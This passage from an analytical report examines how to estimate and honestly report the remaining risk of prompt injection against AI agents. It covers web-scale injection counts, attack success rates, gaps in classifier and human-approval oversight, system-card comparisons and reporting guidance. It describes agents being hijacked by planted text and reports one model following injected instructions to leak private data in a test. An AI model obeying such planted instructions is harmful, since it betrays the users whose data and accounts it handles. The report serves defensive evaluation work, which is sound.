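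**How often the agent meets hostile content (n).** Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a month would meet an injection about once every ten years.

That figure is a poor estimate of n for most agents. Agents don't open pages at random, and the search didn't cover email. Many of the injections also weren't attacks on users. Site operators had placed about 81% of them, and common aims were to protect content from AI systems or to detect bots.

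The search also depended on known phrases, so it found mainly familiar wording and can't show what share of hostile pages uses something new. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the cases, but this doesn't establish that agents mostly meet familiar attacks.

Google searched the public web in a similar way, with the same weakness. The injections it found showed little sophistication and few tried to steal data, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

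**How often an attack succeeds (s).** Khodayari and colleagues also tried injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The software that prepares a page for the model can therefore change the risk even when the model and the attack stay the same.

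**What other controls stop (c).** These include action classifiers, human approval and code that blocks certain actions. Monitoring also helps in a way a success rate doesn't measure. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so an operator who notices failed tool calls may catch the attackers early.

**How bad the harm is (h).** An average can hide the worst case, which David C advises planning for. Suppose a successful attack usually costs $200, but one in a hundred exposes a customer database and costs $1 million. The average is then about $10,200, nearly all of it from the rare case.

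### An invented example: the untested family

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent meets ten hostile pages a month. Nine use attack families that the developer has tested, and these succeed 0.2% of the time with all safeguards on. The tenth uses a family that nobody has tested, which succeeds 60% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks per month is

9 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.018 + 0.6 = 0.618

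That is about seven a year, and 97% of them come from the untested family. The developer could truthfully publish a success rate of 0.2%, but the rate across all the hostile pages this agent meets is 6.2%, about 31 times as high.

The 97% depends on the mix of families and their success rates, not on the figure of ten hostile pages a month, which is far higher than the web searches suggest for random browsing. The next table changes only the mix.

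| Share of hostile pages from the untested family | Expected successes per month | Share of successes from the untested family |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.01 | 99.7% |
| 100% | 6.00 | 100% |

The untested family accounts for half of the successes once it makes up one hostile page in 300. The expected number of successes differs by a factor of 300 between the first and last rows, although the tested rate is 0.2% in every row.

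The untested family would cause most of the successes even at success rates well below 60%, which may be too pessimistic for an unfamiliar attack. In He and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, five attack families that the model had not seen in training succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. At that rate, the untested family would cause about 92% of the successes. Even at 2%, it would cause slightly more than half.

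The mix can change because attackers choose it. In what NIST calls threat shifting, attackers respond to a defence by waiting, picking a weaker target, spending more or changing their method. If a developer blocks the tested families more thoroughly, attackers who notice have a reason to move to something else, and the agent's risk shifts to the lower rows of the table. NIST also warns that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time".

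The example also shows that blocking a step most attacks need can reduce risk more than lowering the tested success rate. Cutting the tested rate from 0.2% to zero would reduce the expected successes only from 0.62 to 0.60 a month. If 80% of the attacks in each group need to send data to an unknown address, and program code blocks all such sending, the expected number falls to about 0.12. The operator can achieve this without knowing what the untested attack looks like.

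### When two layers miss the same attacks

As with the two layers of auto mode, multiplying the miss rates of several controls gives the right value of c only if the controls fail independently. Anthropic's study of human approval, from its August post on auto mode, lets us check this for one pair of controls.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. Two of the four inner cells in this table come from Anthropic's post, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

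| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of all commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, people would have blocked about 16 of those 116. This is probably because the commands that the classifier misses also look harmless to people.

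Multiplying the two miss rates gives 11.0% × 86.4% = 9.5%, or about 100 commands that both would miss. The actual number was 110. The error is small here only because people caught so few of the commands. But adding a person after the classifier would have cut the misses from 116 to 110, less than half the improvement that multiplication predicts.

If all 1,053 comparisons were independent, chance would produce a result this low less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and the evidence is weaker if a few commands appeared many times.

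Human attention also declines during a session. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A single miss rate for human approval therefore overstates the risk in a short session and understates it in a long one.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Asking for fewer, larger decisions might make people review them more carefully. The comparison doesn't prove this, since users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger.

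The study is limited as evidence about prompt injection because it tested dangerous commands, with no planted text for the model to resist. The testers also worked in an environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects.

### What the Apollo Research pilot measured

Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

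On those held-out attacks, the new classifier caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on held-out attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. The 7% figure may still understate the classifier's miss rate on new attacks, because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier.

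The 2% matters if an attacker keeps failed attempts and retries them on the new version. If the held-out results applied to the whole set, the new classifier would miss about eight attacks in a hundred, including nearly two that the old version stopped.

Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's failures, so they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate could be lower for the agent's ordinary mistakes and higher for an attacker who works against the new version for longer than two weeks.

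The same post contains three results for auto mode. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands and 7% of Apollo's attacks, yet none of the 720 injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs evaluation succeeded. These results don't conflict because they measure different things. The tester study measured the classifier's response to commands that were already dangerous, and Apollo's pilot also measured the classifier's misses. In the injection test, an attack could succeed only if the model first followed the planted text, which it almost never did. If an attacker found a text that reliably hijacked the model, the 11% and 7% miss rates would be better guides to the remaining protection than the injection test's 0% success rate.

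### How low is low enough?

Whether a success rate is low enough depends on how an organisation decides which risks matter. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary standard, calls the basis for that decision "risk criteria". People who disagree about prompt injection often accept the same test results but apply different criteria.

Simon Willison judges defences by what a determined attacker can achieve. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, he calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one successful theft. In a later post, he remains unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, since they are "non-deterministic by nature". After Rehberger's attack on auto mode, Willison agreed with him that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, an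 isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach.

A sandbox also leaves some risk, because a hijacked agent can still damage whatever is inside it, but an operator can list those things in advance. Willison's argument is strongest for a valuable target that an attacker can try repeatedly. It is weaker when an attacker hides text on a web page and never checks the results. A filter that stops 99% of such attacks is still useful, because it spares 99% of the would-be victims.

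OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It aims to find new attacks before criminals do, fix them quickly and keep making attacks harder to carry out. It also asks users to limit their own exposure, for example by keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Google takes a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

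The comparison with scams works best for payments, where a bank can count its losses. But a company may never learn that an agent copied a document to an outsider. OpenAI's post gives no count of successful attacks or losses, so readers can't tell whether the risk is under control the way a bank's fraud losses might be.

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests on falling attack success rates and on a comparison with what users would do without it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, partly supports the first point. He considers prevention impossible in general but writes that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". On the second, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether, so the alternative to auto mode for those users is no review.

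Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0, for something easily reversed, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker than the tester study. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode's percentage would fall if the systems flagged more minor incidents in that mode, even if auto mode prevented nothing.

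Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, and more actions could in principle outweigh a safer check on each one. In the tester study, the classifier let through about one-eighth as many dangerous commands as people did, so the agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many to cancel the benefit. This strongly supports auto mode over habitual clicking, but not over a sandbox, which the study didn't test. The study also didn't cover other products, though in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

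David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can remove, and he tells buyers to beware of any that claims to "stop" it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be unsuitable for a language model. According to tairc, that would apply when nobody can reliably contain misuse of the agent's powers, meaningful human approval isn't feasible, a failure would be irreversible, or the institution can't monitor and respond to incidents. A good benchmark score doesn't change any of these conditions.

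David C's position is compatible with the other three because he doesn't object to every use of agents. A company could accept Anthropic's evidence for a coding assistant, run the assistant in a sandbox as Willison advises, and still refuse to connect an agent to its payroll. The drawback of his approach is that an operator who considers only the worst case may reject a useful system even when that case is very unlikely.

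### Evidence that would separate the positions

The disagreement between Willison and OpenAI depends largely on how hard it is to break a deployed product. Researchers could measure this by paying skilled people to attack each new version and recording the hours and money they spend before the first success. If the cost keeps rising until it exceeds what a criminal could gain from most victims, managing the risk like fraud becomes more reasonable. If one researcher can still find a reliable attack on each version in a few days, Willison's objection stands, no matter how rarely known attacks succeed.

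Supporting OpenAI's position also requires a record of real incidents showing how many attacks succeeded per million sessions, what they cost, how long they went unnoticed and how much of the damage was reversed. It would have to allow for undetected thefts. If victims notice only one theft in five, the true number is five times the recorded count. Companies could estimate the detection rate by staging harmless thefts of dummy data and checking how many their own monitoring catches.

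A randomised trial would test Anthropic's comparison better than the flagged sessions do. It would assign developers to manual approval, auto mode or a sandbox, and testers would attack all three with methods adapted to each. The trial should count harm per completed task, because auto mode gets more work done. A large advantage for auto mode over manual approval would support making auto mode the default, while a large advantage for the sandbox would support Willison's advice.

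David C's question is harder to settle by experiment. Evidence can show whether an operator would notice a hijacked agent in time and whether the damage could be undone, but not how much harm is acceptable, especially when the agent holds the data of people who don't benefit from its use.

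## What developers report now and what standards ask for

Most operators can't run thousands of attacks themselves, so they start their estimate of residual risk from what the developer has published. The main source is the system card, a document released with a model that describes how it was tested. In September 2026, Anthropic published cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies report progress against prompt injection, but they measure it differently, and no standard specifies which measure to use.

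### What each developer tested

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card covers four surfaces: coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Anthropic ran largely the same tests as for Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for indirect injection. One is an average over tests with GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The other comes from Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks collected in its competitions. SecurityWeek reported a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario.

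| Test | Surfaces | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, own tests | Coding, computer use, browser | Adaptive program; professional red-teamers for the browser | 200 per scenario; 10 in the browser | Results with and without | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, benchmark | Coding, tool use, computer use | Fixed set of 1,804 | Up to 15 in the Opus 5 card | General classifiers only | Gray Swan |
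| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | One average for all | Automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, benchmark | Coding, tool use, computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 | 1, 10 and 15 | On | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 2.5, email test | Email | Adaptive | Many, with feedback | Not stated | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI does not report a separate injection rate for browsing, where several Claude models did worst. A company that wants to use Astra as a browser agent therefore has to guess how well the average rate applies to that use.

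Google's figures look the worst. An adaptive attack that needed no knowledge of the model's internal workings succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Such high rates may reflect a strong attack rather than a weak model. Google later tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, but neither test covers Gemini 4, its current model.

Anthropic has also released a newer model than the one in the table, and announced it on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card by Mowshowitz (2026), includes a section on prompt injection.

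Disclosure has improved quickly. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. According to the same site, OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 still covered prompt injection in only one section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models nearly always pass it, and it now also publishes the results of an outside test.

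Developers still report margins of error inconsistently. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests, and it took half of those prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It mentions neither precaution in its account of the injection tests. Anthropic gives margins for some results in the Fable 5.1 card, such as 99.67% ± 0.66% for harmless responses to harmful election requests. But its table on malicious coding requests has no margins, and according to a note under the table, the best scores are marked without taking margins of error into account.

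Figures for benign utility are even harder to find. OpenAI writes that training against GPT-Red preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for this alongside the injection scores. Anthropic also gives no utility figure for its browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode.

The model named on the card may not be the one that answers. Classifiers in Fable 5.1 block some requests on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic's products can then pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests because customers will encounter it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model.

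If that is right, a customer's risk depends mostly on how often their work reaches Opus 4.8. Suppose 2% of browsing tasks reach it, and attacks on those tasks succeed 31.5% of the time, as they did against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Those tasks would add about 0.6 percentage points to the overall attack success rate. An operator can't do this calculation without knowing how often its own tasks fall back to Opus 4.8.

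### Why a robustness score can't be compared with success within k attempts

One test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic could have described the first result as a robustness score of 82.2%. A reader who saw "82.2% robust" for one product and "78.6% breached" for another would think the first was far safer, although both figures describe the same model in the same test.

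A robustness score is 100% minus the average attack success rate per attempt. The Astra card gives GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, a score of 96.23% against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same result as an attack success rate of 3.77%.

The score doesn't determine the success rate within k attempts, but it does limit it under some assumptions. Let p be the average success rate per attempt, and suppose that each scenario has its own fixed rate and that attempts are independent. Then

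p ≤ success within k attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k

The earlier formula, which assumes that all scenarios are equally difficult, gives the upper limit. The lower limit applies if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the others. The next table shows both limits for 15 attempts, calculated from OpenAI's robustness scores, alongside the rates from Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | Robustness score, GPT-Red | Success per attempt | Possible success within 15 attempts | Gray Swan's rate within 15 attempts |
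|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 3.77% | 3.8% to 43.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% | 0.2% to 3.1% | 8.5% |

For Sol, the possible range is so wide that the score is little help in judging how well a persistent attacker would do. For Astra, Gray Swan's rate is outside the range, so the number of attempts can't by itself explain the difference from OpenAI's result. Gray Swan's attacks, tasks or scoring must have been harder on Astra than OpenAI's, even though Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on.

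The measured improvement from Sol to Astra also differs between the two tests. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18 against GPT-Red and by a factor of about 3 on Gray Swan's benchmark. This is likely in part because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach for Astra, so the GPT-Red test partly measures how well the model has learned to resist one attacker. The threefold improvement is better evidence about attacks from other sources, but it may include the effect of safeguards. OpenAI states that safeguards were on for Astra but doesn't say whether they were on for Sol.

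Another result in the Astra card shows how little a score from one set of attacks can predict. In the alignment chapter, OpenAI describes an agent working on a browsing task that finds a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. This is indirect prompt injection by OpenAI's definition, because the instructions are in third-party content and are meant to redirect the agent. Sol followed them 52% of the time, despite its robustness score of 96.23%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for Sol, but never followed the instructions.

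OpenAI designed the message board test to provoke failures and revised it repeatedly, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. But an attacker would also revise the text until it worked. A reader who read only the section on prompt injection would miss this result.

As TechRepublic notes of the GPT-5.6 rates, they describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a live product.

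### When the label stays the same but the test changes

Two figures can also be incomparable even when they share a benchmark and a measure. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic published a Gray Swan result of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its September card, OpenAI reported 27.0% within 15 attempts for the same model. Between the two cards, the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to about 1,800 attacks, and Anthropic reported 37 scenarios in its own September card.

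Buyers who compare Astra's 8.5% with the 2.0% that Opus 5 achieved in July may conclude that Astra is about four times as easy to attack, but Astra faced the newer attacks. If those attacks raised every model's rate in the same proportion as Sol's, Opus 5 would score about 2.7%. That would still be well below 8.5%, but nobody has shown that the new attacks affect all models equally.

Gray Swan also tested the models with different safeguards. Claude models had their general blocking classifiers but no protections specific to prompt injection, while Astra had safeguards enabled.

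The source of the attacks also favours some models. Anthropic notes that models which were targets in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them. The attacks on Astra came from competitions held by April 2026, five months before its release, so the benchmark presumably tests Astra against attacks developed against other models. A new model may therefore look better than an old one partly because nobody has had a chance to attack it yet.

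Third-party summaries can leave out details needed for a comparison. Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in a coding test with adaptive attacks. Anthropic later reported the same 0.41% for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, with a content scanner on. The later card lists 7.03% for Opus 4.8 without a scanner. Comparing 0.41% with 7.03% would make the newer model's improvement look much larger than it does in Digital Applied's summary.

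Developers also revise their own tests. In the Fable 5.1 card, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeds on 96.9% of permitted coding-security requests, compared with 91.55% in an earlier card. Anthropic attributes such changes to updates to the evaluation. Readers who compare a new model's score with an old model's score from its own launch can therefore mistake a change in the test for progress. It is safer to compare both models' scores from the same card.

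### What the summary of a card can hide

In the summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model, when attackers target it as an agent. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula disagreed with this presentation in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They write that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

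Anthropic's browser results support the criticism of the model. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. The Mythos Preview figure comes from an earlier card than the Mythos 5 figure, but both cards give the same rate for Opus 4.8, so the test probably didn't change. Mythos 5's rate falls between the other two, but it is about five times that of Mythos Preview and close to Opus 4.8's. The safeguards did better than Simula's description suggests, at least in this test, where no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded with auto mode on.

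The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar problem. Right after reporting good injection results, Anthropic says the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves.

Employees often paste emails, contracts and web pages into assistants, and a stranger may have written any of them. None of the surfaces in the first table covers this case. It also does not fit neatly into the usual definitions, because the hostile text comes from a third party but arrives in the user's message.

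Private data can also leak without any attacker. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant cases. Its rate was 4.5% with the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The same policy cut the older Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. Still, an operator worried about leaks needs this result as well as the injection scores.

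### Guidance that deals with prompt injection

Several public bodies and community groups have published advice on prompt injection. None of it is binding on developers.

NIST issued its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile describes direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, one of the 12 risks it covers. One of its roughly 200 suggested actions is to red-team a system to assess its resistance to attacks such as prompt injection. NIST does not specify what kind of attacker to use, how many attempts to allow or what to publish afterwards.

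NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is more detailed. The March 2025 edition has a section on indirect prompt injection, which sorts the attacks by whether they make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or expose private data. NIST accepts that existing defences don't stop every technique, and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary, which would help with comparisons, but it isn't a test procedure.

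The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its recommendations include limiting the model's privileges, requiring human approval for risky actions and running regular attack simulations. In December 2025 it added a list for agents, which starts with the hijacking of an agent's goal. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, from November 2025, has separate entries for direct and indirect injection. It is the most practical of these documents, but it is meant to help a team find weaknesses in an application. Estimating how often attacks succeed is a different task that requires rules about sampling and attacker effort.

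CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the agent hijacking experiments, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. A month earlier, CAISI had asked the public for information on agent security and named indirect prompt injection as one of the threats. The initiative is the most likely source of a US standard for testing agents, but the announcement contained no requirements.

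### Guidance on reporting evaluations

Other documents are more specific about how to report a test but aren't about prompt injection.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* and invited comments until the end of March. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, recording the settings, and analysing and reporting the results with their uncertainty. Following this advice would fix several of the problems above, including missing margins of error and unexplained changes in the test. The draft is about automated benchmarks for language models in general, so it applies well to a fixed set of recorded injections. But it wasn't written to address the questions raised by contests among human attackers or by searches that adapt to each defence.

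The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's binding AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its internal rules for meeting such obligations, covers the code.

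The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It calls for rigorous evaluations, independent external evaluators in many cases, and protections that withstand adversarial pressure. It always requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward one customer's email to a thief fits none of these well. Assessments may still cover prompt injection where a hijacked agent could contribute to one of the four risks. Developers send the detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to manage the risks, so this reporting may not help a company choosing between two agents.

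The closest thing to a full reporting standard comes from biosecurity. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The disclosures cover how the test relates to the threat, how the developer scored the answers, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how certain the results are and how they affected the developer's conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

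Most of these questions also apply to prompt injection. How hard testers try to bring out a model's ability corresponds to how hard attackers try, because a weak attempt makes the model look safe in both cases. To answer these questions for Astra's robustness score of 99.79%, OpenAI would have to publish the mix of tasks, the number of attempts and a margin of error next to the score.

Standards for testing dangerous knowledge are hard to apply in full to prompt-injection defences. A test of dangerous knowledge measures what a model can do, and its result changes little when people learn about the test. Attackers adapt to a prompt-injection defence, so a standard for this field would also have to cover adaptive attacks and specify how soon a result goes out of date.

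### The gap between the two

Some guidance covers prompt injection and some specifies what developers should publish, but none does both. A developer could follow NIST's and OWASP's advice on prompt injection and still report only a single robustness score, without the number of attempts, a margin of error or a measure of lost work.

In some respects developers already do more than the guidance calls for. Anthropic publishes rates for each surface with and without safeguards, and OpenAI includes an outside benchmark on which its new model does worse than on OpenAI's own test, though these documents require neither. But developers can change or withdraw what they publish voluntarily. Each company also decides which measure goes in the summary, and has an obvious interest in choosing a favourable one.

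For now, Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a common measure, since both Anthropic and OpenAI use it and an outside firm runs it. Its results would be much easier to compare if every developer named the version used and published one run with all safeguards off and another with the product's normal safeguards on. This would require only an agreement between Gray Swan and its customers, not a new law or standard. The benchmark would still use recorded attacks, so it couldn't replace an adaptive test.

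## What an honest report of remaining risk contains

No standard specifies what developers should publish about prompt injection, but researchers and security groups have proposed most of what a good report needs. An honest report leaves readers no more or less confident than the evidence justifies, and even a true statement can mislead them in either direction.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a factor just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had read the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate but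 expressed more certainty than the company had.

Reports can also make readers less confident than they should be. "Attackers can hijack this agent" is true of every model in Gray Swan's competitions, so a buyer can't learn from it whether attackers needed about 12 attempts per success or about 200, the two extremes in the later competition.

### What to include

| The report states | Without it, a reader may |
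|---|---|
| The system and version tested, with settings and permissions | Apply the result to a product with a different set-up |
| The harm that counted as a success | Take a test of odd replies for a test of data theft |
| The attack families tried and not tried | Take many similar attacks for broad coverage |
| What the attackers knew and how hard they tried | Mistake a weak attack for a strong defence |
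| The number of attempts per scenario | Compare a rate for one try with a rate for 200 |
| Counts, with an interval | Take a zero from a small test for immunity |
| The worst scenario beside the average | Miss the one task on which attacks often work |
| Benign utility | Choose a defence that blocks ordinary work |
| Known failures, fixed or not | Assume that nobody has broken the system |
| Who paid and who chose the attacks | Overlook a reason to go easy on the product |
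| The date | Rely on a result that newer attacks have overtaken |
| What would trigger a retest | Assume that the result survives every update |

Many of these items appear in two checklists, one by tairc for prompt-injection tests and one in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) for security studies of language models in general. Both call for a description of the whole system, including its tools and the safeguards around the model. tairc accepts that some of this may be confidential but insists that the record exist, because nobody can interpret or repeat the test without it.

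To describe the harm, tairc would report the "maximum authority crossed", meaning how far the most successful attack got, rather than the share of attacks that produced a suspicious sentence. But the maximum is the same whether the worst attack works once in two tries or once in 100,000, so readers also need to know how often that attack works.

Listing attack families requires a shared way to describe them. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (*The Devil is in the Context*, 2026) propose nine two-way distinctions, such as whether the system trusts the source of the planted text, whether the user can see it, and whether it is meant to change the agent's memory. They ask developers of defences to state which categories they tested and which they consider out of scope. Together, the nine benchmarks they examined left 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories untested.

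An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows why the untested part matters. They took 40 AgentDojo cases in which no attack succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, even without an added defence. They generated 40 variants with a chosen combination of three properties, and 7 succeeded (17.5%). By the rule of three, zero successes in the original 40 cases gave an upper bound of about 7.5% on the success rate, but that bound applied only to attacks like the original ones. The comparison is rough because some variants also changed the user's task or what counted as a success.

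The same experiment shows why a report should give utility alongside the attack success rate. 7.5% of the variants succeeded against an input detector, and the same share succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections. But the agent completed 40% of the users' tasks with the detector, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. These completion rates were measured under attack, so a full report would also include the rates for ordinary use. Dhouib and colleagues call it essential to report both kinds of utility with the attack success rate.

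Utility also includes cost and delay. In the Progent test by Narisetty and colleagues, the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. tairc would also record false alarms and the burden on people who review flagged actions.

Neither checklist explicitly includes a margin of error. The advice to report one comes from statistical work such as Miller's and from NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations. Publishing the counts for each scenario is even more useful than an interval, because readers can then check whether successful attacks were clustered and calculate an interval that accounts for clustering. The counts also show which scenario is worst. For example, every success in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 came from the same scenario. tairc warns against relying on totals when a few serious failures account for most of the risk.

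*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends stating what the attackers could see and control, and whether the attack needed many queries. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page has different access from one who can edit a tool's description.

The accuracy of a list of known failures depends on the test records behind it. tairc recommends that testers keep malformed cases, false alarms and disagreements between graders, because deleting them can make a defence look more reliable than it was.

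Funding is common enough that a rule against it would exclude much of the best evidence. The UK AI Security Institute and AI developers sponsored Gray Swan's later competition. The paper on it, by Dziemian and colleagues, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets. It lists the sponsors and the authors' employers, so readers can take them into account. Who chose the attacks may matter more than who paid, because a developer that picks them can avoid its product's weak points without changing any results. OpenAI says it lets outside teams use their own methods in some external tests.

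Test results also go out of date. Providers can change a closed model without announcing it, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends repeating tests over time. A report can name the specific events that would prompt a retest, such as a new model, a changed classifier, wider permissions or a published attack that works. Outsiders can observe most of these events and tell when a retest is overdue.

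### Rewriting "0.00% attack success"

Suppose a product page summarises the auto mode evaluation as "0.00% attack success". The two decimal places suggest a rate below 0.005%. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60,000 independent attempts without a success, whereas Trajectory Labs made 720 per model.

tairc recommends limiting such a conclusion to the documented conditions and attack effort, and then naming the risks that remain. Here is a version that does so:

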